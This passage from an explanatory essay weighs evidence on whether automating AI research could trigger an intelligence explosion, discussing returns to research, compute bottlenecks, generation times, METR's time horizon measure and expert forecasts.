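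An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Suppose AI doubled engineers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last four points would have added about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably rising, so their estimate is weak evidence about the next few models.

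### After full automation

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen once AI does all the research. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 and conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, by which they mean years of progress in months or less.

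This is consistent with the first paper. Under full automation, doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, so x is 1 by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate x for a period when people still did much of the work.

| | r | x | r times x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, recent models | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| The same r after full automation | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Lowest r cited by Chan and colleagues, full automation | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
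| Highest r cited by Chan and colleagues, full automation | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 |

Chan and colleagues cite the first paper and agree that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold. The disagreement is over r, and the evidence on r is poor.

The higher estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared efficiency gains in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models with the number of papers published in each field. Counting papers leaves out unpublished work and ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. The 90 per cent ranges for r are 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2, so only the last excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year and those inputs by about 1.15, which makes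 r about 0.96.

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate if the higher estimates are right. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so p is 1.39 and each doubling of efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and the calculation gives infinite efficiency two months later.

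A λ of 1.40 is odd, though, because λ is supposed to allow for crowding and so should not exceed 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. We can estimate the ratio of λ to β from steady growth in the past, but not either number separately. If both were half as large, r would be the same and the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

The value of λ also matters because automation could enlarge the workforce suddenly. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Chan and colleagues calculate that expert-level AI would give the company the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, at roughly 500,000 tokens per researcher per day. If these replaced a human staff of 2,000, the workforce would grow 10,000-fold. With λ at 0.5, research would go 100 times as fast. With λ at 1.40, it would go about 400,000 times as fast and produce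 a year's progress every 80 seconds, which is absurd because most experiments take longer than that. Chan and colleagues' calculation avoids this jump by starting from the current pace. But economists have mostly tested the equation on growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows how far beyond that it holds.

### How much research AI already does

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves writing code.

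Such shares are hard to convert into a value for x. If that 26 per cent took no human time and everything else stayed the same, each person would get only 35 per cent more done. AI may also be doing work that nobody would have bothered with before. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more research. Even an eightfold gain in research, spread over the same 16 points of capability, would be 13 per cent per point, which is still below 15 per cent.

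Productivity studies give lower figures than Anthropic's engineers do. A 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed down experienced open-source programmers. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4 per cent per point. The surveys all rely on people's own judgement, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

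AI's research ability is also uneven. When Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next research step with people's, Claude Mythos Preview chose better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Recent models also beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

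One METR experiment casts doubt on the assumption that running more copies of an AI system is equivalent to adding researchers. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. Human contributors' time on this task costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Their results come from a single run, but if the pattern is general, L = CA greatly overstates the workforce, because the millionth copy would mostly look for ideas that the others had already found.

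AI may also improve only some of the processes that training depends on. If two processes use equal amounts of computing power and AI makes one of them 1,000 times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which the loop sustains itself for a while and then stalls because of the part AI cannot improve.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

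Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, but they still share a fixed number of chips for their experiments. How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Let K be computing power for experiments and L research labour, both set at 1 today. If they matter equally at the start, a standard formula for research effort is

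R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and R approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ).

| σ | Largest possible increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case like the third row, where unlimited AI labour speeds up software progress about 30-fold. A year's progress would then take 12 days, so this ceiling would prevent a singularity but not an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense.

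*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This implies a σ of 2.58 and no serious bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. This version counts the near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, even an unlimited AI workforce could not speed up research without more experiments.

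Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate. When their calculation holds training computing power fixed, research computing power is fixed too, so the result reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices. The first estimate drops to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently, which is below the threshold of 1 but close enough that the true value could be on either side.

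Ho and Whitfill consider the borderline case, σ = 1, in which there is no ceiling but AI labour contributes only in proportion to labour's share of research spending. They put that share at about a third, so full automation gives an x of 1/3 instead of 1. Multiplying the central estimates of r by 1/3 reduces 1.2 to 0.4 and 1.9 to 0.6, so all of them fall below the threshold.

The same correction applies to the estimate for recent models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity raises research effort by only about 1.6-fold, and x falls from 0.56 to 0.19. Cunningham and colleagues mention that gains in research tend to be smaller than gains on human tasks, but they do not adjust their figure of 9 per cent for this.

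Experiments could settle more of this than further analysis of old data. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points to another bottleneck in innovations that help mainly in large training runs, but also argues that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress.

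### How long one round takes

In a differential equation, feedback is continuous, but a new AI system cannot help design its successor until someone has trained it. Ord's main result is about this delay, called the generation time.

With p = 2, k = 1 and a starting value of 1, A reaches infinity at t = 1 in the continuous equation. If the gains instead arrive in rounds that each take one unit of time, each round adds A² to A. After the first five rounds, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is much faster than exponential, but A is always finite.

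Ord proves that a singularity in such a process requires both that the gains add up to infinity and that the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total.

Yudkowsky's example of AI researchers who keep doubling the speed of their own computers meets both conditions, as does a similar one that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. The doublings continue without limit, and the rounds that produce them take a total of 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 years.

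Suppose, however, that no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, but each later one takes a month, so growth becomes exponential. At the end of the fourth year, when the original model reaches infinity, speed has doubled six times. A year later it has doubled 18 times, a 262,144-fold increase. Ord thinks some minimum time per round is likely. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over the research, continue exponentially at the new pace and eventually level off.

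Some parts of AI development go through generations much faster than others. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares three feedback loops and gives rough odds that each would accelerate on its own after full automation.

| What AI improves | Chance of acceleration | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | about three months to train a new model |
| Chip technology | about 65% | many months to adapt factories and make new chips |
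| Chip production | about 80% | years to build new factories |

These odds are the judgement of a few researchers and leave out obstacles such as regulation. The strongest feedback loops are also the slowest. Historically, doubling research inputs for chips has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar, a much higher return than any central estimate for AI software. Even if an explosion doesn't start in software, it could therefore start later through chips, which would give governments more time to prepare.

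Ord also shows that you can't tell whether a process leads to a singularity from returns measured over a finite range. If the nth round of a process takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so there is never a singularity. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 100.6 years, and the process reaches infinity by then if its gains are unlimited. But the first million rounds take 14.4 years in the first process and 13.5 in the second, so nobody could tell the two apart from noisy data.

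Measurements of r have the same limitation. A value above 1 is evidence that progress will accelerate while r stays above 1, but r can change, and Chan and colleagues accept that it must eventually fall below 1. Rising growth rates also don't prove that growth will reach infinity. A system that improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and continued that pattern, would never reach it.

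For most practical purposes, how short the rounds can get matters more than whether the mathematical process ends in a singularity. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which are far easier to measure than the returns to intelligence.

### A score that can reach infinity harmlessly

METR's *time horizon* is one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. It rates AI systems by how long people take to do the tasks the systems can complete. According to Chan and colleagues, it has doubled about every three months since 2024, and if that trend continued, by mid-2028 AI systems could complete projects that take people several months.

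Ord compares the time horizon to the average time between failures, which engineers use to rate machines. This average becomes infinite when the last failure disappears, as does the number of questions a program answers per mistake, even though the change is small. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system never failed at the kinds of computer task in METR's test. It might still learn slowly or lack originality, and another system might solve much harder problems.

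A singularity in this score would also be unlikely to drive an intelligence explosion, because the score measures how long a system can keep working, not how quickly it can produce a successor. But the 2028 extrapolation does not depend on an infinite score. Reliable work on projects lasting months would matter a great deal if the test's tasks resemble real research closely enough.

A logarithmic scale such as Elo can make exponential growth look steady, but it doesn't remove a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm does too. The singularity disappears only on a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of tasks completed.

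### What forecasters and AI researchers expect

Forecasts have varied widely. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) 8 per cent, that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Effective computing power combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, since a system could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

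The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel instead expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers in about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason for the change. That progress shows how well AI can reason when it can check its own answers, as it can in some work on algorithms. But a mathematician can check a proof without training a large model, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about research that needs expensive experiments.

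Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and has a median date of 2040 for full automation. The evidence on r and σ is compatible with either Erdil's view or Patel's, so the difference between them is roughly what one would expect.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people named computing power as a possible limit and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected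 coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail, and some academics said that colleagues who discussed an intelligence explosion risked looking like cranks. More sceptical participants replied that companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate. The companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, so experience inside them cannot fully explain the difference in views.

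The numbers are more reliable for these 25 people than for AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before Anthropic's figures for automated work rose sharply.
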